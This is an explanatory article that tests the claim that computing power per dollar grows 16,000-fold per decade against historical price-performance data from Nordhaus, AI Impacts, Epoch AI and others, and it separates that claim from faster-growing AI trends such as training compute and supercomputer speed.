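# The claim that computing power at constant cost grows 16,000-fold per decade, and its limits

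## What growth by a factor of 16,000 per decade means

Price-performance in computing is the amount of computing power that a unit of money buys, adjusted for inflation. It has risen ever since people began to build electronic computers, and forecasters usually describe the rise as exponential, meaning that it grows by the same factor over any two periods of equal length. The claim that this factor is about 16,000 per decade is unusually strong. If it were true, $1,000 spent on hardware at the end of a decade would buy 16,000 times as much computing power as $1,000 at the start, adjusted for inflation. The computing power that originally cost $1,000 would then cost about six cents.

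The claim is about how much computing power a fixed sum buys, so it excludes growth that comes from spending more. Suppose a company builds a computer 16,000 times as powerful as the one it owned ten years earlier, but spends 160 times as much on it. Price-performance has risen 100-fold, and the other factor of 160 came from higher spending.

Computing power is the number of operations a machine completes per second. In scientific and AI work, the operation usually counted is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, so speed is given in FLOP/s. Authors differ in how they relate computing power to cost. Waltz (1988), in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, divided the cost of a machine by its speed in millions of standard operations per second, typically additions or multiplications. Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, the text of his Turing Award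 lecture, multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and divided the result by the price of the system for three years. The choice of measure can change the result. For example, a chip that doubles its speed by working on numbers half as long improves by a factor of two on Waltz's measure but does not improve on Gray's.

Adjusting for inflation has a small effect compared with the fall in computing prices. Waltz estimated that the price of computer memory fell by seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million) over thirty-five years, or by eight (a factor of a hundred million) after adjusting for inflation.

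### Converting the rate

When a quantity grows exponentially at a steady rate, its growth factor per decade, the number it is multiplied by every ten years, determines its doubling time, and vice versa.

Price-performance would have to double about every 8.6 months to grow 16,000-fold in a decade. Fourteen doublings give 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so a factor of 16,000 takes almost exactly fourteen (13.97). Dividing the 120 months in a decade by 14 gives about 8.6 months per doubling.

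Growth by a factor of 16,000 per decade is growth by a factor of about 2.63 per year, the tenth root of 16,000. The price of a fixed amount of computing would then fall by 62% each year, to 1/2.63 of its previous level. Since log₁₀ 16,000 ≈ 4.2, the claim amounts to 4.2 orders of magnitude per decade, or a tenfold gain about every 28 or 29 months.

In general, a quantity that doubles every *d* months grows over a decade by a factor of 2 raised to the power 120/*d*.

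| Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor per decade | Factor over two decades | Years to reach 16,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 months | 2.63 | 16,000 | 256 million | 10 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 14 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | about 100 | about 10,000 | 21 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 | 1,024 | 28 |
| 30 months | 1.32 | 16 | 256 | 35 |

Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect on total growth. Shortening it from 12 months to 8.6, a cut of less than a third, multiplies a decade's growth by 16.

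If $1,000 buys a machine that performs one billion FLOP/s, and price-performance doubles every 30 months, the same $1,000 will buy 16 billion FLOP/s after ten years and 256 billion after twenty. With a 24-month doubling, it will buy 32 billion and then about one trillion. With an 18-month doubling, it will buy about 100 billion and then 10 trillion, and with a 12-month doubling, one trillion and then one quadrillion (a thousand trillion). At the claimed rate of 16,000-fold per decade, the figures are 16 trillion and 256 quadrillion. After twenty years at that rate, one dollar would buy the equivalent of 256,000 of the original machines, compared with about one machine under a 24-month doubling.

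After ten years, the curve that doubles every 8.6 months is 500 times higher than the one that doubles every 24 months. After twenty years, it is 250,000 times higher. An error in the assumed growth rate that is tolerable in a three- or four-year forecast can therefore ruin a twenty-year one.

Economists tend to report yearly falls in price, so their results can be compared with the 62% yearly fall that 16,000-fold growth per decade implies. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, cites early studies that found declines of 15 to 30% a year and later ones that found 25 to 45%. Even a 45% yearly fall would produce a gain of only about 400-fold over ten years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

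### Why Moore's law is a different claim

The best-known growth rate in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore was counting components, though many people have read his law as a statement about computing per dollar.

Moore made the first version of his prediction while working at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but fewer of the finished chips work, and past some point this loss outweighs the saving. At any given time, a certain number of components per chip therefore gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore observed that it had doubled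 roughly every year, saw no reason why this should not continue for at least ten more years, and projected 65,000 components by 1975.

The doubling held, but in his second statement, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Carver Mead named the trend "Moore's law", according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's article on the law's origin. The 18-month doubling period often associated with the law did not come from Moore, who insisted that he had never given it, as the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) notes.

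Even in Moore's 1965 article, the number of components per chip and the cost per component change at different rates. Moore expected the chip with the lowest cost per component to grow from 50 components to about 1,000 in five years, a factor of 20, while the manufacturing cost of each component fell to a tenth. The larger chip would therefore cost twice as much to make, and a manufacturer would get ten times as many components per dollar, not 20.

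Components per dollar are still some way from operations per dollar. How much arithmetic a chip can do depends on how fast its transistors switch and on what they are there for. Moore pointed out in 1965 that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area, so computing can outpace the count. It can also lag behind, since transistors that only store data do no arithmetic. The 1975 point on Moore's own curve was a memory chip of 16,384 bits. (That this is 2¹⁴ again is a coincidence.)

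A chip is also only part of what a buyer pays for. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) estimated that semiconductor density was improving by about 60% a year in the 1990s, but that the fixed costs of packaging and distribution held the fall in the price of complete systems to about 20% a year. Over a decade, these rates compound to factors of about 100 and 10, respectively.

Bell and Gray nonetheless used "Moore's Law" to mean 60% annual growth in processing, storage and networks, which they equated with doubling every 18 months and a factor of 100 per decade. This looser usage is common, which probably explains why people cite Moore's law in support of claims about computing per dollar. But even the yearly doubling that Moore proposed in 1965, the fastest rate he ever proposed, gives a factor of 1,024 per decade, about one-sixteenth of the claimed 16,000.

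### Where the figure might come from

The figure of 16,000 per decade has no known published source. Several early AI forecasters dated the arrival of human-level machines by estimating when hardware as powerful as a brain would become affordable, which required a growth rate for computing per dollar. The rates they chose are all lower, most by a wide margin.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was the most cautious. He assumed that the cost of computing halves about every four years, which gives a factor of 1,000 in forty years and less than 6 per decade. He also assumed that the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community, which would include artificial computer scientists once they existed. The doubling time would therefore shrink from four years to 8.6 months when the community had grown to about 5.6 times its original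 size. Growth at that rate, 16,000-fold per decade, would then result from advanced AI, so a forecaster could not use it to predict when such AI will arrive.

The bolder forecasts were of 1,000-fold growth per decade. Waltz took that number from the stated goal of a programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and concluded that $20 million would buy a computer with the processing power of a brain by 2012. He thought the goal realistic because the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with up to 65,536 processors, had reached its speed without exotic materials or extreme miniaturization. But he also argued that the cost of processing should fall as fast as the cost of memory, because parallel machines use mass-produced processors. By his figures, memory became ten times cheaper every five years, which implies only 100-fold growth per decade.

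A decade earlier, Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, had found the same tenfold fall every five years in the price of an electronic switch. He forecast that the cost of computing would fall faster over the next decade, by a factor of 1,000. It would fall 100-fold in the first five years, as cheap processors opened up a mass market, and then the usual tenfold in the next five. The forecast for the first five years is the closest any of these authors came to the claim, since it implies that computing power at constant cost doubles every nine months, which would give a factor of 10,000 if it continued for ten years. But Moravec expected the faster fall to be temporary, like those he had seen with transistor radios and pocket calculators.

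By the late 1990s, a factor of 1,000 per decade was being used to describe recent growth as well as hopes for the future. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) put the current growth in computing per dollar at that level, and Gray judged that price-performance had doubled every year since 1985. Gray attributed part of this doubling to software. He estimated annual improvements of 60% from hardware and 40% from software, and the hardware improvement alone gives a factor of about 110 per decade.

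Some growth figures in this literature are closer to 16,000, but they are for other quantities. Bell and Gray remarked that algorithms had improved as fast as hardware, and two factors of 100 multiply to 10,000 per decade. This is the increase in how fast a computer finishes a given task, while operations per second per dollar have risen only by the hardware factor of 100. Gray also mentioned a prediction by the writer George Gilder that deployed bandwidth, the capacity of installed communication lines, would triple every year. That is a doubling about every eight months, slightly faster than the claimed rate, but companies can increase deployed bandwidth simply by spending more.

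Two slips in arithmetic would also produce the number. Both are guesses, and nothing ties either of them to the claim's actual history.

The 16,000 figure may come from a mistaken time span. Fourteen doublings give a factor of 16,384, but at 17 months each they take 238 months, just under twenty years. Someone could have started from a doubling time of about a year and a half, calculated the growth over two decades and labelled the result "per decade".

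A factor of 16,000 can also come from double counting. Suppose that $1,000 buys one billion FLOP/s today and 128 billion FLOP/s ten years from now. Speed at a given price will have risen 128-fold. The same improvement can be described as a 128-fold fall in the price of a given speed, since a billion FLOP/s will cost $7.81 instead of $1,000. Anyone who treats these as separate gains and multiplies them gets 128 × 128 = 16,384. That would be right only if the machine with 128 billion FLOP/s sold for $7.81.

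Multiplying factors is sound when they are independent, as they are in Moore's 1975 paper. Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips grew about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design of circuits and devices. A chip can grow in area without its lines becoming finer, so each factor accounts for growth that the others leave out, and the total came from a separate count of components. A rise in speed per dollar and a fall in dollars per unit of speed are not independent, because neither can happen without the other. Correcting the double count gives growth of 128-fold per decade, and correcting the mistaken time span gives nearly the same figure. That is a doubling about every 17 months, close to the popular version of Moore's law.

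## How fast computing per dollar has grown

Researchers have traced the price of computing back to the nineteenth century. Their estimates of how fast computing per dollar has grown since the 1940s range from less than twofold to about 1,700-fold per decade. The estimates differ partly because growth was much faster in some periods than in others, and partly because researchers count different things as computing power and as cost.

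### Choices in measuring price-performance

The peak speed of a chip is the number of operations per second it would complete if its arithmetic units never had to wait. It follows from the chip's design, so it is easy to find and compare. Real programs run more slowly, by an amount that depends on the program. Researchers measure actual speed with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, but two benchmarks can give different growth rates for the same machines. In *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing*, Nordhaus compared two tests of everyday software on 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar rose at a rate equivalent to 45-fold per decade on one test and 11-fold on the other. He asked about the gap but found no explanation.

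Coyle and Hampton found a wider gap between tests of how quickly a processor finishes one task and tests of how many tasks it finishes in a given time. For whole-number arithmetic between 2000 and 2005, single-task speed per dollar grew at a rate of 13-fold per decade, and throughput per dollar at 350-fold. The gain in throughput helps someone with thousands of separate jobs to run, but not someone with one long calculation that cannot be split up.

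The number format also matters, because shorter numbers allow more operations per second. It matters most for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video that now do much of the computing for AI. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, found that 32-bit GPU speed per dollar rose in the years up to 2017, while 64-bit speed per dollar fell. Manufacturers had apparently given up 64-bit speed, which games and AI rarely need, and some GPUs ran up to 32 times slower in that format.

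Growth can look faster when measured with shorter number formats. Bergal (2019) estimated that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers, and 1.8 years for 16-bit numbers with an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. At these rates, price-performance grows about 5-fold, 10-fold and 47-fold per decade. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing, doubted the fastest estimate because it was based on only nine data points. In Epoch AI's own larger sample, 16-bit and 32-bit price-performance grew at about the same rate.

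Growth per dollar also depends on which costs are counted. A processor is no use without the rest of the computer, and in late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor sold for $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. Nordhaus used the prices of whole computers, which include disks, ports and software that do no computing. To estimate the effect, he assumed that computing accounted for all of a computer's price in 1965 but only a quarter of it in 2005. Under that assumption, counting only the computing share of the price would raise growth over those forty years from about 90-fold to about 120-fold per decade.

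Nordhaus also converted purchase prices into a cost of ownership. He charged 10% of a machine's price each year for interest and another 10% for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 machine costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before operating costs. As long as the percentages and hours stay the same, this part of the cost falls as fast as the purchase price. If operating costs, such as electricity, fall more slowly than the price of hardware, computing per dollar of total cost grows more slowly than computing per dollar of hardware.

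Rental prices are a poor guide to the cost of hardware. AI Impacts reported that in 2015 renting computers over the internet (cloud computing) cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of getting the same computing. The hourly price of one rented machine then fell from $1.17 to $0.62 in two and a half years, which is a rate of decline of about 13-fold per decade. Because the markup is so large, the price can fall without any change in the hardware. Coyle and Hampton found that the inflation-adjusted price of two popular classes of Amazon machine fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the British market.

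A researcher must also choose between tracking the best value on sale and tracking what people buy. Epoch AI calculated that Google's TPU v6e AI chip delivers about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average AI chip bought at the end of 2025. Most of the spending went to Nvidia, which has higher profit margins. But few buyers could have bought the TPU at the price Epoch AI used, which is what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Buyers also spent over $4 billion in early 2025 on Nvidia's H20, which offered about a third of the computing per dollar of the older H100.

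Adjusting for inflation makes less difference. Epoch AI's current growth rate for AI chips' computing per dollar is 49% a year with the adjustment and 45% without it, which compound to 54-fold and 41-fold per decade. Over longer periods, it matters whether the price of computing is compared with other prices or with wages. Nordhaus found that between 1850 and 2006, computing became 7 trillion times cheaper relative to prices in general and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages.

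Two Nvidia chips released nine years apart show how much the result can depend on whether operations are weighted by the length of the numbers they use. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Like Gray, Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits, so shorter numbers alone do not count as a gain. The GB300 reaches its peak speed with 4-bit numbers, while the shortest numbers with a fractional part that the P100 handles have 16 bits. Counting all operations equally would therefore give four times as much growth, 800-fold in speed and about 150-fold per dollar. Over ten years at the same rate, growth per dollar would be about 55-fold on Epoch AI's measure and about 250-fold on a plain count of operations.

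### Why peak speeds flatter newer chips

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and it can fetch only so much data per second, a limit known as memory bandwidth. When arithmetic speed grows faster than bandwidth, the chip's arithmetic units spend more of their time idle, which peak speed does not reflect.

The P100 can read about 0.73 terabytes per second from its memory, and the GB300 about 8, an 11-fold increase. Since the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much, bandwidth per dollar has only doubled in nine years, while arithmetic per dollar has risen 37-fold. Memory capacity rose from 16 to 288 gigabytes, roughly a threefold gain per dollar.

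Suppose a task takes 100 seconds on the P100, with 50 spent on arithmetic and 50 on moving data. On the GB300, the arithmetic would take a quarter of a second and moving the data about 4.5 seconds. The whole task would run 21 times as fast, not 200, and the gain per dollar would be less than fourfold. Shorter numbers would help, because a 4-bit number takes a quarter as long to fetch as a 16-bit one. A task that does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches would also come closer to the full gain. But some important tasks do little arithmetic per number. For example, a language model writing a reply for one user has to read most of its stored numbers from memory for each word or part of a word it produces.

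Limited memory capacity slows computing in another way. When a model is too big for one chip's memory, its operators have to divide it among several chips, which then wait for data from each other over links slower than their own memory.

Memory access speed was already lagging in the era of desktop computers. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who collected hardware prices for a 2008 study of whether computers could emulate a brain, found that memory per dollar had grown about 120-fold per decade, faster than processing power grew in their data. But the time to fetch an item from memory had fallen only about 3.4-fold per decade since the late 1980s.

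AI Impacts guessed that peak speed exceeds achieved speed by a roughly constant factor, which would make both grow at the same rate. The guess is reasonable if memory and arithmetic improve at similar rates. They did not between the P100 and the GB300, so growth in peak speed per dollar is closer to an upper limit on the growth in achieved speed per dollar for users of these chips.

### From hand calculation to the personal computer

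The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record and revised it several times. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) covered 107 devices, and by 2007 he had price and performance data for 253, from mechanical calculators to Dell desktops. He measured computing power relative to a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

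No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several together. For the earliest machines he used the speed of addition. For many later machines he used formulas such as Moravec's, which divides the amount of information in an operation by the average time an operation takes, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The amount of information rises with the length of the numbers and the size of the memory. For recent computers he used benchmarks that include playing chess, compressing files and simulating fluid flow.

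Chaining tests in this way could let errors build up. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a desktop computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test, and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index. The two results are close, but the test covered only simple arithmetic, so it cannot show whether the index is right about more complex work.

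*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) estimated that computing improved by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the Second World War, or about 1.3 per decade. Growth sped up sharply in the 1940s, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. A 2001 draft of the paper gave average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, which is 80-fold per decade. The 2002 revision, with 187 devices, lowered this to nearly 50% a year, or 58-fold per decade.

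The 2007 version gives a logarithmic rate of 45% a year since 1945, which equals an ordinary rate of 57%. Logarithmic rates describe growth that compounds continuously. Nordhaus had switched to them, so the 45% is not a lower estimate. The growth factor per decade is *e* (about 2.718) raised to ten times the logarithmic rate, which here is e^4.5, or 90-fold.

Growth varied widely around these averages. The table gives the 2007 version's figures for how fast the price of computing fell, with the corresponding growth in computing per dollar.

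| Period | Logarithmic rate per year | Factor per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 91 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 70 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 38 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 9 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 1,700 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 440 |

The figure for 1985–1995 is by far the highest, but it is less certain than the long-run average. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus split the data at 1980 and 1990 and found growth of 70% a year in the 1980s and 80% in the 1990s. Those rates imply about 270-fold growth between 1985 and 1995, a sixth of the later estimate. The two versions use different machines and different breakpoints, and a trend fitted to a single decade is sensitive to both.

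Tests of ordinary software also suggest slower growth. Nordhaus linked several editions of a personal computer benchmark to cover 1992 to 2002 and found that performance per dollar rose about 180-fold, compared with about 490-fold in his own index.

Government statistics show much slower growth still. The official US price index for personal computers implies a gain of about 17-fold per decade between 1990 and 2004. Statisticians build such indexes by estimating how much each feature, such as memory or disk, adds to a computer's price. Nordhaus objected that the official indexes didn't measure how fast a computer does its work. But his own index leaves out much of what buyers paid for. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* points out that storage and input and output equipment made up most of the cost of some systems. The economist Robert Gordon's index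 of mainframe prices, which accounts for features like these, fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983, or about eightfold per decade. This is far less than Nordhaus found for most of the period.

Nordhaus's approach fits the claim better because the claim is about computing power at constant cost, not the general usefulness of computers. It is also the approach most favourable to the claim.

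### Slower growth after 2000

Other researchers, using partly different data, have found similar long-run rates. Sandberg and Bostrom used John McCallum's list of processor prices. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports their finding that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9), or about 61-fold per decade. FLOP/s per dollar grew more slowly, at tenfold every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2), or about 20-fold per decade. An instruction can be any basic step a processor takes, such as moving a number from one place to another, so the two measures can grow at different rates.

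AI Impacts compared these results with Nordhaus's and two other datasets, and concluded that computing per dollar had probably grown tenfold every four years over the 25 years to 2015, or about 320-fold per decade. The datasets use different measures of speed, and they are not fully independent, because Nordhaus and one of the others both drew on machines that Moravec had listed. Even so, growth was faster from the 1990s than in the 1970s and 1980s in every dataset that covers both periods in enough detail.

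The growth then slowed. Using data from about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts estimated that the cheapest computing was improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, or between four- and tenfold per decade. It first compared the peak 32-bit speeds of GPUs and similar processors with what appeared to be their launch prices. It then took measured performance and prices at the time from old copies of a benchmark website and tracked a GPU near the top of the site's best-value list, which gave about sevenfold growth per decade.

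The agreement makes it unlikely that the slow growth came from using peak speeds or launch prices. The number format could still have affected the result, because neither set of data would have counted a GPU's faster 16-bit arithmetic, which was becoming important for AI in those years.

Coyle and Hampton found the same slowdown in ordinary processors. They extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching benchmark scores to prices for individual chips, and fitted separate trends to three periods. Averaged over their four benchmarks, computing per dollar grew at a rate of about 90-fold per decade from 2000 to 2005, 8-fold from 2005 to 2015, and 1.4-fold from 2015 to 2022. Computing per dollar fell after 2015 on one benchmark, which measured single-task speed with fractional numbers. They suggested that demand from AI and other heavy users of such arithmetic may have kept prices up. Pandemic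 shortages probably also helped keep prices up, though the slowdown began earlier. Most of the scores came from high-end servers, so the results may not apply to home computers.

Computing per dollar grew faster for GPUs. Epoch AI's 2022 study combined two earlier datasets to compare 32-bit FLOP/s with price for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is about 17-fold growth per decade. Growth was slower, about 10-fold per decade, among GPUs that offered the most computing per dollar in the month of their release.

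Computing per dollar grew faster, about 29-fold per decade, among the 26 GPUs in the data that AI researchers had used to train well-known models. With so few chips, the estimate is rough, and its confidence interval runs from about 9-fold to 90-fold. Epoch AI also suggested that researchers may have moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew. If so, part of the faster growth came from their buying choices rather than progress in hardware.

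When Coyle and Hampton fitted two trends to the same 470 GPUs, they found growth of about 27-fold per decade before 2015 and 6.5-fold after. The later rate falls within the range AI Impacts estimated. The AI Impacts and Epoch AI estimates therefore conflict less than they appear to, because Epoch AI's single trend over fifteen years averaged a fast period with a slow one.

### AI chips since 2023

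The most recent figures are from Epoch AI's series for AI accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks. It covers 24 of them, from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Unlike the earlier studies, which gave each model of chip equal weight however few people bought it, the series follows the money. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold),

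where Σ means a sum over all the chips on the market. A chip that accounts for half of the quarter's spending therefore has half of the weight in the average.

In the first quarter of 2023, a dollar (in constant 2025 dollars) bought about 560 billion bit-operations (operations times bits) per second. By the last quarter of 2025, it bought about 1.4 trillion. A trend fitted to all twelve quarters shows growth of 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. If that continued for ten years, computing per dollar would grow about 54-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of current estimates, still gave the rate as 49% in November 2026. The same page gives higher growth rates for the total computing power of the chips sold and for the computing used to train models, both of which also rise when companies spend more.

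The estimate is uncertain even for the years it covers, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year, or 22-fold to 160-fold per decade. It also depends on the fitting method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year and 28-fold per decade. The fitted trend is steeper because the average fell slightly during 2023 before rising.

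Growth was also very uneven. Until mid-2024, price-performance rose by only 6% a year, too slow to double in a decade. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. By the end of 2025, these two chips accounted for about four-fifths of all spending in the series. The H100, which they replaced, had become only about 25% better value since early 2023, because of modest price cuts and general inflation. Nearly all of the growth since 2023 therefore came from one change of generation. Judging whether 49% a year is typical would require data on several more such changes.

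Nvidia does not publish a standard price for most of its chips, so Epoch AI estimated prices from reported deals and executives' statements. It kept each chip except the H100 at one price, so the series leaves out later discounts on the others. The prices cover the chip or the card that carries it, not a full server. The series also uses peak speeds, which overstate the gain for tasks that depend on memory. The data end before the memory shortage of 2026 could affect prices.

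Despite these problems, the recent rate of 54-fold per decade is close to the average of 58-fold that Nordhaus estimated in 2002 for the years since 1940. It is about three times the rate Epoch AI found for GPUs between 2006 and 2021, but that comparison is loose because Epoch AI's study counted 32-bit operations and treated all GPU models equally.

### The fastest growth on record

None of these datasets contains a ten-year period in which price-performance grew anywhere near 16,000-fold. The table gives the period of fastest growth in each of the main datasets. Not all of these periods last ten years, so the last column gives the growth each rate would produce over a decade.

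| Data | Fastest stretch | Factor per decade |
|---|---|---|
| *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* | 1985–1995 | 1,700 |
| Wikipedia's list of cheap machines, as analysed by AI Impacts | 1997–2015 | 1,500 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions per second | the years before 2008 | 720 |
| Coyle and Hampton, throughput with fractional numbers | 2000–2005 | 400 |
| Nordhaus, 2002 version | 1990–2001 | 360 |
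| Epoch AI, AI chips bought | 2023–2025 | 54 |

The two highest entries are among the least reliable. An earlier version of Nordhaus's paper contradicts his figure for 1985–1995. The other entry relies on a Wikipedia list that AI Impacts called dubious. AI Impacts could not confirm the list's price for 2015, which was less than a tenth of any price it could find. If that price was ten times too low, growth from 1997 to 2015 was about 400-fold per decade.

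Comparing typical machines instead of fitted trends gives a slightly higher figure. In Nordhaus's 2007 data, the median computer of the 1990s gave about 2,300 times as much computing per dollar as the median computer of the 1980s. This is the largest gain over roughly ten years in any of these sources, and the claimed 16,000-fold gain is about seven times as large.

Even the most favorable measure gives growth well below 16,000-fold per decade. Operations per second rose about 800-fold from the P100 to the GB300 if 4-bit and 16-bit operations count equally. That is a growth factor of about 1,700 per decade, but it ignores the GB300's higher price and so does not measure price-performance.

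Growth over shorter periods also falls below the claimed rate, which requires price-performance to grow by a factor of 2.63 every year. In the fastest part of Epoch AI's series, as Blackwell chips replaced older ones, price-performance roughly doubled in a year.

Price-performance has grown 16,000-fold before, but it took more than a decade. At the rates in Nordhaus's 2007 version, the fastest such rise began in 1985 and took nearly 14 years. At the rates in his 2002 version, it took about 17. A 16,000-fold rise would take 24 years at 49% a year, and about 34 at the rate Epoch AI found for GPUs between 2006 and 2021.

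## Faster trends that are not computing per dollar

Several quantities in AI grow about 16,000-fold per decade, or much faster. Computing per dollar contributes to all of them, but so do other factors, such as higher spending, longer training and better software. The table converts their recent yearly rates into growth over a decade. For comparison, the claimed rate is 2.63-fold per year.

| Quantity | Change per year | Factor per decade | Other contributors |
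|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold rise | 54 | none |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold rise | 9,500 | spending on chips |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold rise | 9,500 | spending per machine |
| The same, company-owned machines only | 2.7-fold rise | 20,600 | spending per machine |
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5-fold rise | 9.8 million | spending, training time |
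| Price of a fixed benchmark score | 13-fold fall | 140 billion | algorithms, competition |

### More chips and bigger machines

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Total computing power sold equals the money spent multiplied by computing per dollar. Since computing per dollar has risen by 49% a year, spending must have grown roughly 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49), though the two rates cover slightly different periods. At that rate, spending would grow about 180-fold in a decade.

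The same calculation works for individual machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

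The peak 16-bit speed of these machines grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. Over a decade, that range compounds to between 6,300-fold and 20,600-fold, which includes the claimed 16,000-fold. The speed of company-owned machines grew faster than that of government and university machines, which grew 1.9-fold a year.

Growth in a machine's speed equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in speed per dollar. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold a year after inflation. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 leaves growth of about 1.32-fold a year in speed per dollar:

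| | Speed | = Spending | × Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per year | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.32 |
| Per decade | 9,500 | 610 | 16 |

Without the rise in spending, growth falls from 9,500-fold to about 16-fold per decade, a thousandth of the claimed 16,000-fold. This is close to the 17-fold that Epoch AI found for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Combining the ends of the confidence intervals for speed and cost gives a range of 4-fold to 58-fold. Pilz and colleagues expect most of the cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true cost. Public owners, who had many of the early machines, often get discounts. If those discounts made the early machines look cheap, costs rose more slowly than the estimated trend and speed per dollar rose faster.

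Better chips and more chips each contributed about 1.6-fold a year to the growth in speed. But hardware cost per chip also rose by roughly 19% a year, so only part of the gain in speed per chip was a gain in speed per dollar.

The leading machine in 2019, the US government's Summit, cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI for an estimated $7 billion. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit and cost 35 times as much, so its speed per dollar was only about 1.6 times as high. If both trends continued for ten years after Colossus, the leading machine would be 9,500 times as fast as Colossus and cost over $4 trillion.

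### Computing used in training

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Because it measures total work rather than speed, it also rises when a company trains a model for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total rise over that period is about 10,000-fold.

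Pilz and colleagues divided the growth in training compute into the effects of faster machines and longer training. The speed of company-owned machines grew 3.0-fold a year, measured in each chip's fastest number format, down to 8 bits. Training runs became 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, which matches an earlier estimate for 2018 to 2024. Training time cannot keep growing at this rate for long, because the largest runs in 2030 would then last about 16 months.

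Epoch AI also estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by this figure shows that operations per dollar grow 1.43-fold a year, or about 35-fold per decade. Higher spending accounts for the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

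Training compute grew even faster in the 2010s. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that it had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. The company attributed most of this growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Between 1959 and 2012, training compute had doubled only about every two years. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, puts the total rise since 2010 at a trillion-fold in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), from 10¹⁴ operations to over 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2025. That is about 100-million-fold per decade.

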